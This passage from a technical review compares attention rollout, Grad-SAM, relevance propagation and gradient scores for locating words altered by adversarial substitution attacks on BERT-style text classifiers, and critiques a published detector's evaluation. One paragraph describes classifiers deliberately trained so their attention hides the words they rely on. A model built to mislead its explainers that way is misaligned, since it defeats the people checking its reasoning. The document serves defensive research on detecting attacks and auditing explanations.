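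Rollout first averages the heads in each layer $\ell$ to get one matrix $A^{(\ell)}$. It then allows for the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output so that each position keeps part of its old vector. Abnar and Zuidema represent this by mixing the attention matrix in equal parts with the identity matrix $I$. Finally, they multiply the matrices of all $L$ layers, with later layers on the left:

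$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,A^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\,\hat{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ is the sum of the weights of all paths from position $i$ in the last layer to input token $j$, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it. Each token's score is its entry in the classification token's row of $R$.

Take a text with three tokens: the classification token, "film" and "terrible", in that order. Suppose the two layers of a small model have these attention matrices:

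$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.4 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the last layer, the classification token gives "film" 0.6 and "terrible" 0.4. Mixing in the identity matrix gives

$$\hat{A}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.3 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

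The top row of the product $\hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}$ is 0.5 times the first row of $\hat{A}^{(1)}$, plus 0.3 times the second, plus 0.2 times the third, which gives 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. "Terrible" now ranks above "film" because the position of "film" had already drawn much of its information from "terrible" in the first layer.

Rollout still ignores the value vectors, so it has the same main weakness as raw attention. It also gives the same scores for every class, which the PyHealth library's documentation calls "class-agnostic". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information along, not of how the model's internal vectors change.

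Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should agree with "key", not "cabinets". They compared attention scores with gradients and with a replacement test that, like DeepWordBug's Replace-1, swaps each token for an "unknown" token. They also compared attention with gradients in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned on film-review sentences from SST-2. The table gives Spearman correlations for the last layer.

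| Attention score | Verb task, replacement test | Verb task, gradients | SST-2, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Attention flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Attention flow, the other method in the paper, treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow from the classification token in the final layer to each input token. The smallest weight on a path limits its flow, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path. Flow is much slower than rollout, and its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so it is a poor choice for long reviews.

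Rollout clearly improves on raw attention in the verb task. In the sentiment task, which is more relevant to adversarial substitutions, all three attention scores are nearly unrelated to gradients, though Abnar and Zuidema used only 100 texts for it, compared with 2,000 for the verb task. Gradient and attention rankings must overlap to some extent in Lopardo and colleagues' one-layer model, but they hardly do in this six-layer classifier.

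A defender cannot tell from a low correlation with gradients which ranking better finds altered words. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, similarly criticize the rollout paper for using no benchmark in which the important words were known independently of the network. An attacker's edits provide such a benchmark.

### Does attention explain predictions?

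Before rollout appeared, researchers were arguing about whether attention weights explain predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied classifiers in which a BiLSTM reads the text in both directions and a single attention layer then averages its outputs. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction.

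The attention weights were compared with two other measures of word importance, the effect of deleting each word and the absolute value of gradient times input, the latter computed with the attention weights held fixed. Kendall's correlation measures the agreement between rankings. It is 1 when two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 when they agree on only half of the pairs. A simpler model, which processes each word separately before averaging, served as a comparison. The ranges below cover the two classes in each dataset.

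| Dataset | BiLSTM: attention and gradients | BiLSTM: attention and deletion | Simpler model: attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News (Business or World) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |

A correlation of 0.37 means that attention and gradients order about 68% of word pairs the same way. Agreement is much higher in the simpler model, probably because each of its vectors represents only one word. In a BiLSTM, as in a transformer, the vector at one position may carry information from the whole text.

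To test whether different attention weights change the prediction, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights of each text 100 times, and often found little change in the output. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights concentrated on "waste" and the alternative ones on "was", and the model's output was 0.01 with both. The main exception was recognizing diabetes in hospital notes. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights did change the prediction, perhaps because a few words were enough to identify the diagnosis.

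Serrano and Smith (2019) altered the attention weights of trained text classifiers and observed the effect on the predictions. According to Lopardo and colleagues, Serrano and Smith concluded that attention predicts word importance only noisily and is not a reliable indicator of it.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected to how Jain and Wallace constructed alternative attention weights, and less to their correlation test. Jain and Wallace's search sets the weights independently of the parameters that compute them, so the trained model might never produce the weights the search finds. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to produce different attention, and concluded that the earlier work had not disproved the usefulness of attention.

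For finding altered words, the correlation test is more relevant than the shuffling test. A defender reads the weights that the classifier produced for one text, so it doesn't matter whether other weights would have led to the same label. A ranking could therefore find every altered word and still fail the shuffling test.

The correlations may understate how useful attention is for locating substitutions. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that attention might agree well with the other measures on the most important words and differ mainly in how it orders the unimportant ones, which would not matter to a defender who inspects only the top few words. Biccari's *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* reports a similar pattern in transformers that predict age from metabolic measurements. Rollout agreed with approximate Shapley values, another measure of importance, on some highly ranked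 variables, but only weakly across the complete rankings.

Agreement between methods is a weak test of explanations, and Neely and colleagues (2021), as summarized by Lopardo and colleagues, argue against using it unless a ground truth is available. Lopardo and colleagues favor gradient and perturbation methods, arguing that attention leaves out everything the network does after computing the weights. Their proof covers only one layer, but they cite related evidence from other transformers. For example, Wen and colleagues (2024) used artificial bracket languages to show that a layer's attention pattern can be almost random while the model remains highly accurate.

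### Separators, first tokens and misleading attention

Much of a transformer's attention goes to tokens that are not words in the text. Clark and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found that over half of the attention in several of BERT's middle and later layers goes to separator tokens, which mark the end of a text segment. Changing this attention hardly affected the model's output, so they suggested that a head attends to the separator when its usual function does not apply.

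The separator's share of attention is harmless if a defender uses only the classification token's row in one layer, because dropping the separator from the list leaves the order of the words unchanged. Rollout is affected more, because it traces that share back to whichever words the separator attended to in earlier layers. Those words rise in the ranking even if the separator contributes almost nothing to the prediction.

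In decoder models, the type behind most chatbots, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so early tokens collect more attention regardless of their meaning. If three tokens each spread their attention evenly over the tokens they can attend to, the first receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 in total and the last receives 0.33. Abnar and Zuidema warn that both rollout and flow are biased towards the first tokens in such models, and recommend correcting for how much of the text each position can attend to. Without this correction, a defender would tend to suspect the opening words of every text.

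Whoever trains a classifier can also deliberately make its attention misleading. In the toy classifier, an attention weight of 0.04 times a value of 30 contributes as much to the score as 0.4 times 3, so "terrible" could decide the prediction while receiving almost no attention. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained real models with a penalty on attention to chosen words. The models still relied on those words and lost little accuracy. As with the facade models that distort gradients, this is mainly a risk for defenders who use a classifier that somebody else trained.

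### Learning which heads to use

Mihaila's ExpNet learns from examples how to combine attention weights, whereas the scores described so far use a fixed rule. For each token, it takes 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, one in each direction between the classification token and that token for each of the 12 heads. A small network with 16 hidden units turns these weights into a probability that the token is important. The training labels mark the words that justify the right class, chosen by human annotators for a hate-speech dataset and mostly by a language model for two others.

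Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it against human annotations on the third. Its F1 scores were 0.398 for film-review sentiment, 0.468 for grammatical errors and 0.473 for hate speech, compared with 0.350, 0.356 and 0.396 for the best of thirteen other methods. Since ExpNet takes only last-layer attention as input, those weights must contain information about important words that the fixed rules discard.

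It is uncertain whether this would help find adversarial substitutions. ExpNet learned to find words that people consider good reasons for a label, and a synonym that flips the label may look like a good reason for the opposite one. Mihaila also trained and tested only on texts that BERT classified correctly, whereas a successful attack always causes a misclassification. A defender could train the same network on attacked texts, with the altered words as labels. That would be a fairer test of how much attention reveals about an attack, though the network might learn patterns specific to one attacker.

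### The rollout variant in the main comparison

Tuck and Verma provide the most direct comparison of attention and gradients for finding altered words. In their tests, rollout did much worse than the gradient norm on word substitutions, which they describe as support for earlier criticism of attention as a measure of importance. But rollout was the only pure attention score they tested, and their version differs from Abnar and Zuidema's in two ways.

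Where Abnar and Zuidema read the classification token's row, Tuck and Verma add up all the rows, so a token's score is the attention it receives from every position:

$$a_j = \sum_i R_{ij}$$

In a 215-word IMDB review, the classification token contributes less than half a percent of this total. The sum would suit a classifier that averages the final vectors of all tokens before predicting, and *Source code for osc.viz.rollout*, a published implementation of rollout, has a separate setting for that kind of model. The sum also suits another part of Tuck and Verma's method, which masks words and measures how far the average of the final vectors moves. It is less suited to explaining a prediction that depends only on the classification token.

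However, summing the rows may have little effect on the ranking in a deep model. Each multiplication averages the rows of the previous result, which tends to make them more alike. Biccari found that this effect strengthened with depth in the age-prediction models. If all the rows of $R$ were nearly identical, summing them would give almost the same ranking as using just one.

The order of multiplication is a more serious matter. Tuck and Verma print the product as

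$$R = \hat{A}^{(1)} \times \cdots \times \hat{A}^{(L)}$$

which is the reverse of the original order. The same formula appears in a longer version of the paper, *Assessing Representation Stability for Transformer Models* (2025). It would be correct if the matrices were transposed, with the attending tokens in the columns, but the rest of the definition (normalizing the rows, then summing over $i$) fits the usual layout.

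Every row of a matrix product is a mixture of the rows of the rightmost matrix. In the original order that matrix belongs to the first layer, whose columns stand for the actual input words. In the printed order it belongs to the last layer, whose columns stand for positions that already hold a blend of many words. The product then no longer traces attention back to the input. The two-layer example shows how much this can matter:

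| Multiplication order | Rows used | Score of "film" | Score of "terrible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Classification token | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Original | All | 1.10 | 1.60 |
| Printed | Classification token | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Printed | All | 1.38 | 1.32 |

In this example, the printed order reverses the ranking but the sum over rows does not, though other matrices could behave differently. Abnar and Zuidema found that raw attention was almost uniform in the upper layers of their verb model. If the same were true of Tuck and Verma's victim classifiers, the printed order would give many words similar scores, and the ranking would be closer to chance.

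The printed formula may be wrong and the code correct, and we can't tell from the published scores which order the experiments used. If the code follows the printed order, Tuck and Verma did not test attention rollout as Abnar and Zuidema defined it. If the code uses the original order, their result is sound evidence against rollout summed over all positions, but weak evidence about the classification token's row or a learned combination of heads. Correctly computed rollout might do poorly too, since it ignores values and was almost unrelated to gradients on SST-2. Running the original version on the same attacked texts would settle the question with little extra work, because it needs only the attention matrices that the experiment already extracts.

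## Combining attention with gradients

Attention weights don't include the values they multiply, but a gradient can supply them. In the toy classifier, $s = \sum_i a_i u_i$, so $\partial s / \partial a_i = u_i$, which is the word's value. This gradient measures how much the score changes with attention to the word, and multiplying it by the attention weight gives the word's contribution to the score, $a_i u_i$.

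| Word | Attention weight $a$ | Gradient $\partial s/\partial a$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| film | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| terrible | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |

"Terrible" now gets the entire score, whereas "film" ranked first by attention and a close second by gradient norm. Lowering every key by 3 put "terrible" last under gradient times input, but it doesn't change this score, because the keys affect the product only through the attention weights, which stay the same.

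The product also identifies the substitute that attention alone missed. Replacing "terrible" with "ghastly" flips the label to "positive". The evidence for that label is $-s$, so "ghastly" scores 0.4 and the other two words score 0.

### Grad-SAM

Defenders have tried one hybrid measure, Grad-SAM (gradient self-attention maps), which Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021) designed to explain BERT's predictions. The defender runs the text through the classifier and keeps the attention matrix $A^{(\ell,h)}$ of every layer $\ell$ and head $h$. A backward pass from one class's logit $z$ then gives a gradient for every entry of every matrix, $G^{(\ell,h)} = \partial z / \partial A^{(\ell,h)}$. Each entry of $G^{(\ell,h)}$ is the rate at which the logit would change if the corresponding attention weight rose and all the others stayed fixed.

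The next step replaces negative gradients with zero and multiplies each remaining gradient by its attention weight. Averaging over the $L$ layers and $H$ heads, and adding up the attention that token $j$ receives from all $N$ positions, gives the token's score:

$$r_j = \frac{1}{LHN} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i=1}^{N} A^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}\, \max\!\big(0,\, G^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}\big)$$

Barkan and colleagues rank tokens and exclude special tokens. Tuck and Verma add up the scores of a word's subword tokens, as they do for their other measures.

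Using gradients settles some choices that attention scores alone leave open. If the classifier predicts from the classification token alone, the other rows of the last layer's attention matrix have zero gradient, so they add nothing to the sum. Attention to separators should also contribute little, since changing it hardly affects the output. But unlike rollout, Grad-SAM does not trace attention in the upper layers back to the input words.

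A defender also has to choose the logit carefully. For tasks with several classes, Barkan and colleagues use the logit of the true class, which the defender does not know, so Tuck and Verma use the predicted one. Some two-class models have only one logit, and Barkan and colleagues' formula uses it unchanged. Positive gradients then always mark support for the same class. In the "ghastly" example, discarding the negative gradients of $s$ would leave every word with a score of zero. The defender must therefore reverse the sign of the logit whenever the attack has flipped the label to the other class.

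Tuck and Verma compute the gradient norm from the loss, but Grad-SAM from a single logit, whose gradient can change even when the probabilities don't. Their comparison therefore varies both the method and the quantity being differentiated.

### What happens to negative gradients

In both the conference paper and the extended version, Tuck and Verma print a formula for Grad-SAM that multiplies attention by its gradient without removing negative values. The original Grad-SAM removes them, a step that Barkan and colleagues call crucial.

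Suppose "terrible" has a weight of 0.4 and a gradient of 3 in one head, and a weight of 0.1 and a gradient of −1 in each of the other eleven. The products of weight and gradient sum to 1.2 − 1.1 = 0.1. If "film" has a weight of 0.2 and a gradient of 1 in one head and zero gradients elsewhere, its sum is 0.2 and it ranks first. Removing the negative gradients puts "terrible" first, with 1.2 against 0.2. Barkan and colleagues report that BERT's matrices contain many near-zero weights with negative gradients, whose sum can cancel the few entries that matter.

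They tested this by keeping only the highest-ranked tokens of each text (20% for AG News and 30% for IMDB), masking the rest and classifying what remained. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, averaged over classes.

| Tokens ranked by | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 0.942 | 0.957 |
| Gradient | 0.863 | 0.933 |
| Classification token's attention | 0.911 | 0.941 |
| Attention gradients, signed | 0.792 | 0.715 |
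| Attention gradients, positive only | 0.911 | 0.946 |
| Attention × gradient, signed | 0.778 | 0.743 |
| Grad-SAM (positive only) | 0.921 | 0.949 |

Removing negative gradients accounts for most of the improvement. Once they are removed, multiplying by the attention weights adds only 0.010 on AG News and 0.003 on IMDB. The signed product, which Tuck and Verma's formula describes, does worse than either plain gradients or plain attention.

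The signed product looks even worse in a later comparison, in which Han, Lee and Lee (2025, *Contrast-CAT*) removed tokens in ranked order and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. Across four review datasets, removing the signed product's highest-ranked tokens first lowered the probability by only 0.05 to 0.11, averaged over different amounts of removal. Removing its lowest-ranked tokens first lowered it by 0.66 to 0.71, about as much as removing the highest-ranked tokens first under the best method in the study. The influential tokens were apparently at the bottom of the signed product's ranking.

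A reversed sign in the code could produce this result, but so could the method itself, because the gradients of the attention weights can all shift by a constant without changing any prediction. In the toy classifier, subtracting 5 from every value and adding 5 to the final score leaves every prediction the same, because the attention weights sum to one. But the values become −5, −5 and −2, and multiplying them by the attention weights gives −0.5 for "the", −2.5 for "film" and −0.8 for "terrible". "The" now ranks first because it has the least attention. Removing negative gradients doesn't help here, since all three words then score zero.

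The same is possible in BERT. Each head adds a constant bias vector to every value, and the output would be exactly the same if the model added that constant after the attention step instead. Moving the bias shifts all the gradients in a row of the attention matrix by the same amount. If the shift is mostly negative, the most attended words get the lowest signed sums. This would fit both the many negative gradients that Barkan and colleagues found and the reversed ranking that Han and colleagues found, though neither group tested it.

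Taking the gradient before the softmax avoids the problem. In the toy classifier, this gradient is the derivative with respect to the key, $a_i(u_i - s)$, which is −0.12, −0.60 and 0.72 with either set of values.

It is unclear whether Tuck and Verma's code removes negative gradients. Their Grad-SAM ranked altered words better than random selection did, so the ranking in their experiments was probably not completely reversed. But if the code follows the printed formula, they tested a version that Barkan and colleagues had already found much weaker.

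### Relevance propagation

Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, which later papers call TransAtt, does trace attention back to the input. It first applies layer-wise relevance propagation. This procedure assigns a relevance of 1 to the class being explained and distributes it backwards through the network, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. For inputs $x_j$ and weights $w_{ji}$, the basic rule is

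$$\rho_j = \sum_i \frac{x_j w_{ji}}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'} w_{j'i}}\, \rho_i$$

where the sums include only positive products. Attention layers multiply two computed matrices together, which breaks the rule's guarantee that the total stays constant, so the method rescales the relevance at those points.

Every attention matrix then has a matching relevance matrix $\rho^{(\ell,h)}$. The method multiplies it by the attention gradients, keeps the positive part, averages over heads and combines the layers as rollout does:

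$$\bar{A}^{(\ell)} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \big(G^{(\ell,h)} \odot \rho^{(\ell,h)}\big)^+, \qquad C = \bar{A}^{(L)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(1)}$$

Here $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication, and the superscript $+$ sets negative entries to zero. The scores are the classification token's row of $C$.

The original paper numbers the blocks from the output backwards, so it writes both this product and the one for rollout from block 1 to block $B$. Tuck and Verma's reversed product for rollout may come from this notation, although they number the layers from the input.

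Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, simplified the method by replacing the relevance matrix with the attention matrix itself:

$$\bar{A}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \big(G^{(\ell,h)} \odot A^{(\ell,h)}\big)^+, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}^{(\ell)} R$$

$R$ starts as the identity matrix, and the update runs from the first layer to the last. Attention weights are never negative, so the positive part of this product equals Grad-SAM's product. Grad-SAM averages across layers, while the generic method multiplies along paths back to the input words. The toy classifier has only one layer, so both methods give 0, 0 and 1.2.

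Tracing the paths may add little accuracy. In a test of TransAtt on images, using only the block nearest the output reduced the pixel accuracy of the highlighted regions from 79.7% to 78.3%. The paper does not include that test on text, where the result could differ.

### AttCAT

Qiang, Pan and colleagues, in *AttCAT*, start from the token vectors instead of the attention weights. For each layer they multiply a token's output vector $x_i^{(\ell)}$ by the gradient of the class logit with respect to that vector. This is gradient times input, applied inside the network. They then weight the result by the token's attention $\alpha_i^{(\ell,h)}$ and add up the layers:

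$$\text{AttCAT}_i = \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \alpha_i^{(\ell,h)} \left( x_i^{(\ell)} \cdot \nabla_{x_i^{(\ell)}} z \right)$$

Qiang and colleagues deliberately keep the sign of each word's score. In "i do not like this movie", which the classifier labels negative, "not" scores 0.72 and "like" scores −0.37. As with gradient times input, the sign could help a defender rule out words that oppose the flipped label.

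They add the layers' scores because multiplying them, as rollout does, let tiny scores in the upper layers reduce the larger ones below to almost nothing. They attribute the tiny scores to token vectors becoming more alike with depth. The last layer's scores also have a simpler explanation. If a classifier reads only the classification token's final vector, the gradient for every other final vector is zero, so the words must score zero in that layer.

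Like gradient times input, AttCAT has the weakness that its scores depend on where zero lies. The toy classifier has no separate output vector for each word, but applying the formula to its embeddings gives 0 for "the", −0.48 for "film" and 0.88 for "terrible". Lowering every key by 3 changes these scores to 0.04, 0.42 and 0.02, so "film" now ranks first.

Han and colleagues' own method, Contrast-CAT, addresses this by subtracting the vectors of a reference text that the classifier gives a probability below 0.001 of belonging to the class in question. It repeats the calculation with 30 reference texts and averages the rankings that do best in a deletion test.

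### How the hybrids compare on ordinary text

Han and colleagues provide the widest comparison. They removed from 10% to 90% of the tokens, highest-ranked first, and the table shows the average fall in the predicted class's probability. A larger fall means that the highest-ranked tokens were more influential.

| Measure | Amazon | Yelp | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.424 | 0.412 | 0.386 | 0.335 |
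| Rollout | 0.327 | 0.282 | 0.329 | 0.339 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.312 | 0.235 | 0.356 | 0.266 |
| TransAtt | 0.461 | 0.473 | 0.432 | 0.458 |
| AttCAT | 0.527 | 0.470 | 0.461 | 0.644 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.654 | 0.738 |

Contrast-CAT leads partly because it selects its rankings with much the same test that the table reports. More surprisingly, Grad-SAM falls below plain attention on all four datasets, although Barkan and colleagues had found it better in most of their tests. They measured something different, the accuracy lost when the top 20% of tokens were masked. Even in that test, the classification token's attention beat Grad-SAM on AG News, lowering accuracy by 17.7 points against 14.0.

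TransAtt and AttCAT beat plain attention more consistently. In Qiang and colleagues' own removal tests, AttCAT came first on five of six datasets. On the sixth, where the task was to recognize paraphrased questions, it came slightly below plain attention.

Two studies tested methods against words marked by people instead of by removing words. On film reviews, TransAtt agreed with the marked passages better than attention, rollout and several other methods, whether it selected 10 tokens or 80. In Mihaila's comparison, the generic method tied for the best of the thirteen existing measures on film-review sentiment, and a method listed as Grad-CAM led on the other two tasks. Mihaila cites Barkan and colleagues for Grad-CAM but describes it as using gradients of the final hidden layer, so it may not be Grad-SAM.

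There is less evidence against plain gradients. Barkan and colleagues found that Grad-SAM did better than a gradient baseline on all four of their datasets. But the "gradients" in Qiang and colleagues' tables are gradients of attention weights, and neither the TransAtt paper nor Han and colleagues included the norm of the embedding gradient.

Han and colleagues also checked whether each method's word ranking changes with the class being explained. The rankings for two different classes had a correlation of 1.00 for attention and rollout, between 0.08 and 0.28 for Grad-SAM, and below 0.05 for AttCAT. They treat a low correlation as a sign of a sound method, but a defender has less reason to value it. With two classes, the gradient norm of the loss orders the words identically for both labels, so it would fail this check completely, yet it ranked altered words better than Grad-SAM did in Tuck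 and Verma's experiments.

Of these hybrids, Tuck and Verma tested only Grad-SAM for finding altered words. The studies that compare TransAtt, the generic method and AttCAT used ordinary texts. A defender could compute the generic method from the same attention matrices and gradients as Grad-SAM. Testing AttCAT would show whether a signed score helps separate substitutes from words that merely attract attention.

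## How the rankings compare on word substitutions

The most direct comparison of these rankings comes from Tuck and Verma's evaluation of Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS), a detector they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. GPS first ranks the words in a text, then decides whether an attacker has altered it. Tuck and Verma generated the attacked texts themselves, so they knew which words had changed and could check each ranking against those words.

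### The GPS experiment

Tuck and Verma compared the gradient norm of the loss, the modified version of attention rollout, Grad-SAM and random selection. The victim classifiers were RoBERTa (125 million parameters), a close relative of BERT, and DeBERTa (184 million parameters), whose attention mechanism handles a word's content and position separately. The researchers tested both on IMDB reviews, Yelp reviews and AG's News items, using three attacks: TextFooler, BERT-Attack and the character-level DeepWordBug. Each of the 18 combinations of classifier, dataset and attack had 5,000 texts for training the detector and 1,000 for testing it.

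Since they kept only attacks that flipped the label, the results don't cover the failed attempts that a deployed classifier would also receive.

GPS processes each text as follows:

1. It runs the text through the victim classifier and averages the final-layer vectors of all tokens except special ones. The average, $v$, represents the text as a whole.
2. It ranks the words and selects the top 20.
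3. It replaces one selected word $k$ with a mask token, leaves the rest of the text as it was, and computes the new average vector $v_k$. The masking sensitivity of the word is the cosine distance between the two vectors, $s_k = 1 - \frac{v \cdot v_k}{\|v\|\,\|v_k\|}$. It repeats this for each of the 20 words.
4. It passes the sensitivities and importance scores to a BiLSTM in the order of the text, with zeros for every word outside the top 20. The BiLSTM, a small network with about 257,000 parameters, classifies the text as attacked or original.

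In the example "The film was severely terrible", masking "terrible" gives a sensitivity of 0.028, compared with 0.012 for "severely" and 0.010 for "film". Masking "awful" in the original sentence gives only 0.014. Tuck and Verma expected this pattern because attacked texts tend to lie close to the boundary between two classes, where small changes have large effects.

The four versions of GPS differ in how they score words. Random selection gives all 20 chosen words an importance score of 1, so the BiLSTM learns nothing from the scores.

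### Scoring a ranking

Recall@k is the share of altered words that rank in the top $k$. It ignores their positions within the top $k$, so when $k$ is 20, two altered words at ranks 1 and 4 count the same as two at ranks 5 and 9. A defender who checks words from the top down would much prefer the first ranking.

NDCG@k, or normalized discounted cumulative gain, takes the order into account. An altered word at rank $i$ earns $1/\log_2(i+1)$ points, which is 1 at the top, 0.63 at rank 2 and 0.23 at rank 20. The measure adds up the points in the top $k$ and divides by the most that any ranking could earn:

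$$\text{NDCG@}k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{\min(k,n)} 1/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $g_i$ is 1 if the word at rank $i$ is altered and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is the number of altered words in the text. With two altered words, the best possible total is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, when they are at ranks 1 and 2. If they are at ranks 1 and 4, the total is 1 + 0.43 = 1.43, and if they are at ranks 5 and 9, it is 0.39 + 0.30 = 0.69.

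| Ranks of the two altered words | Recall@5 | Recall@20 | NDCG@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| 5 and 9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.42 |

NDCG can fall and then rise again as $k$ grows. If a text has two altered words, ranked 1 and 4, NDCG is 1 at $k=1$ because the top word is altered. It drops to 0.61 at $k=2$, where a perfect ranking would have both altered words in the top two, and rises to 0.88 at $k=4$. Tuck and Verma's curves also have this shape, so a dip after the first few ranks does not mean that a ranking is unusually poor there.

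Both measures also depend on the length of the text. Picking 20 words at random from a text of $N$ words finds, on average, $20/N$ of the altered words. The table shows the results expected from random selection, based on the average text lengths and numbers of altered words in Jin and colleagues' TextFooler attacks on BERT. The numbers for RoBERTa and DeBERTa may differ somewhat.

| Dataset | Words in text | Altered words | Recall@20 by chance | NDCG@20 by chance |
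|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 43 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Yelp | 152 | 21 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| IMDB | 215 | 13 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

An NDCG of 0.35 would be worthless on AG News but more than four times the chance level on IMDB.

### Which ranking finds the altered words

For both TextFooler and BERT-Attack, the gradient norm ranks altered words highest, and rollout does much worse. In the extended version of the paper, Tuck and Verma report that the gradient norm and Grad-SAM consistently beat attention and random selection on word substitutions across all three datasets and both classifiers. They present most of these results as curves without exact values, but they do report that the gradient norm reaches an NDCG@20 above 0.7 for TextFooler attacks on RoBERTa with AG News, about twice the chance level in the table.

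The rankings did best on AG News and worst on IMDB. Tuck and Verma suggest that news topics make altered words easier to identify, and that the length of IMDB reviews makes them harder to identify. Length alone could produce this order, because a random ranking would get a much higher NDCG on AG News's shorter articles than on IMDB's reviews. These scores are therefore not good evidence that gradients work better on news than on film reviews.

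Tuck and Verma also tried integrated gradients on one combination, TextFooler attacks on RoBERTa with AG News. The NDCG was 0.640 with 10 gradient computations per text and about 0.645 with 25, 50 or 100. The plain gradient norm did better on the same combination, scoring above 0.7, provided both figures use the same $k$. Yang and colleagues had found integrated gradients more stable when they replaced words to disturb the rankings, but this stability apparently doesn't help to locate substitutions.

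Detection was also less accurate with integrated gradients (0.823 with 100 computations) than with the gradient norm (0.887). Tuck and Verma recommend 50 to 100 computations when time allows, but they report an improvement only over integrated gradients with fewer computations. They don't specify whether they ranked words by signed or absolute scores, so it is unclear from this test whether the sign of a score helps.

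### Does attention fail when many words change?

Tuck and Verma also grouped attacked texts by the number of altered words and computed the average recall@20 in each group. For RoBERTa on Yelp reviews, gradient recall was above 80% for texts with one to six altered words, under all three attacks. Attention recall fell sharply beyond six altered words and was below 40% for the most heavily altered texts. They conclude that attention is less effective at locating altered words when there are more of them. Since the pattern was similar for all three attacks, they attribute it to the number of alterations rather than the kind of attack.

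When a text has more than 20 altered words, recall@20 cannot reach 1, because a list of 20 words can contain at most 20 of them. If the text has $n$ altered words, recall is at most $20/n$, so even a perfect ranking would score 0.4 on a text with 50.

Random selection provides another clue. Its expected recall is $20/N$, which depends on the length of the text and not at all on how many words the attacker changed. Yet Tuck and Verma report that its recall declined in much the same way as attention's. The likely reason is that texts with more altered words are also longer. Two invented reviews show how large the effect can be:

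| Words in review | Altered words | Recall@20 by chance | Highest possible recall@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 250 | 40 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

A ranking that never did better than chance would go from 50% recall on the short review to 8% on the long one. Judged only by the number of altered words, this drop could look like a ranking that worked at first and then failed. The results by dataset are consistent with this effect of text length, since recall was steadiest on AG News, whose texts are short, and lowest on IMDB, whose reviews are the longest.

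The gap between gradients and attention is more convincing because, within each group, both rankings were tested on the same texts with the same limit, and gradients identified more of the altered words. Attention's results declined much as random selection's did, so attention may have been close to chance throughout. Its good results on lightly altered texts may reflect how much of a short text 20 words cover.

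A fairer test would set $k$ to the number of altered words in each text. The highest possible recall would then always be 1, and a random ranking would average $n/N$, the share of words altered. Comparing texts of similar length would also separate the effect of text length from the effect of the number of alterations.

### Detection accuracy

The table below shows Tuck and Verma's detection accuracies, averaged over the six combinations of dataset and classifier. Random guessing would score about 0.5. The last two columns show other detectors they tested for comparison. TextShield's detector combines four LSTMs, each of which takes a different gradient-based importance score as input. Tuck and Verma reimplemented it because the official code was unavailable. The sharpness detector, from Zheng and colleagues (2023), measures how steeply the loss can rise near the input.

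| Attack | Random | Attention | Grad-SAM | Gradient | TextShield | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 0.710 | 0.725 | 0.796 | 0.832 | 0.810 | 0.851 |
| TextFooler | 0.783 | 0.793 | 0.851 | 0.894 | 0.861 | 0.870 |

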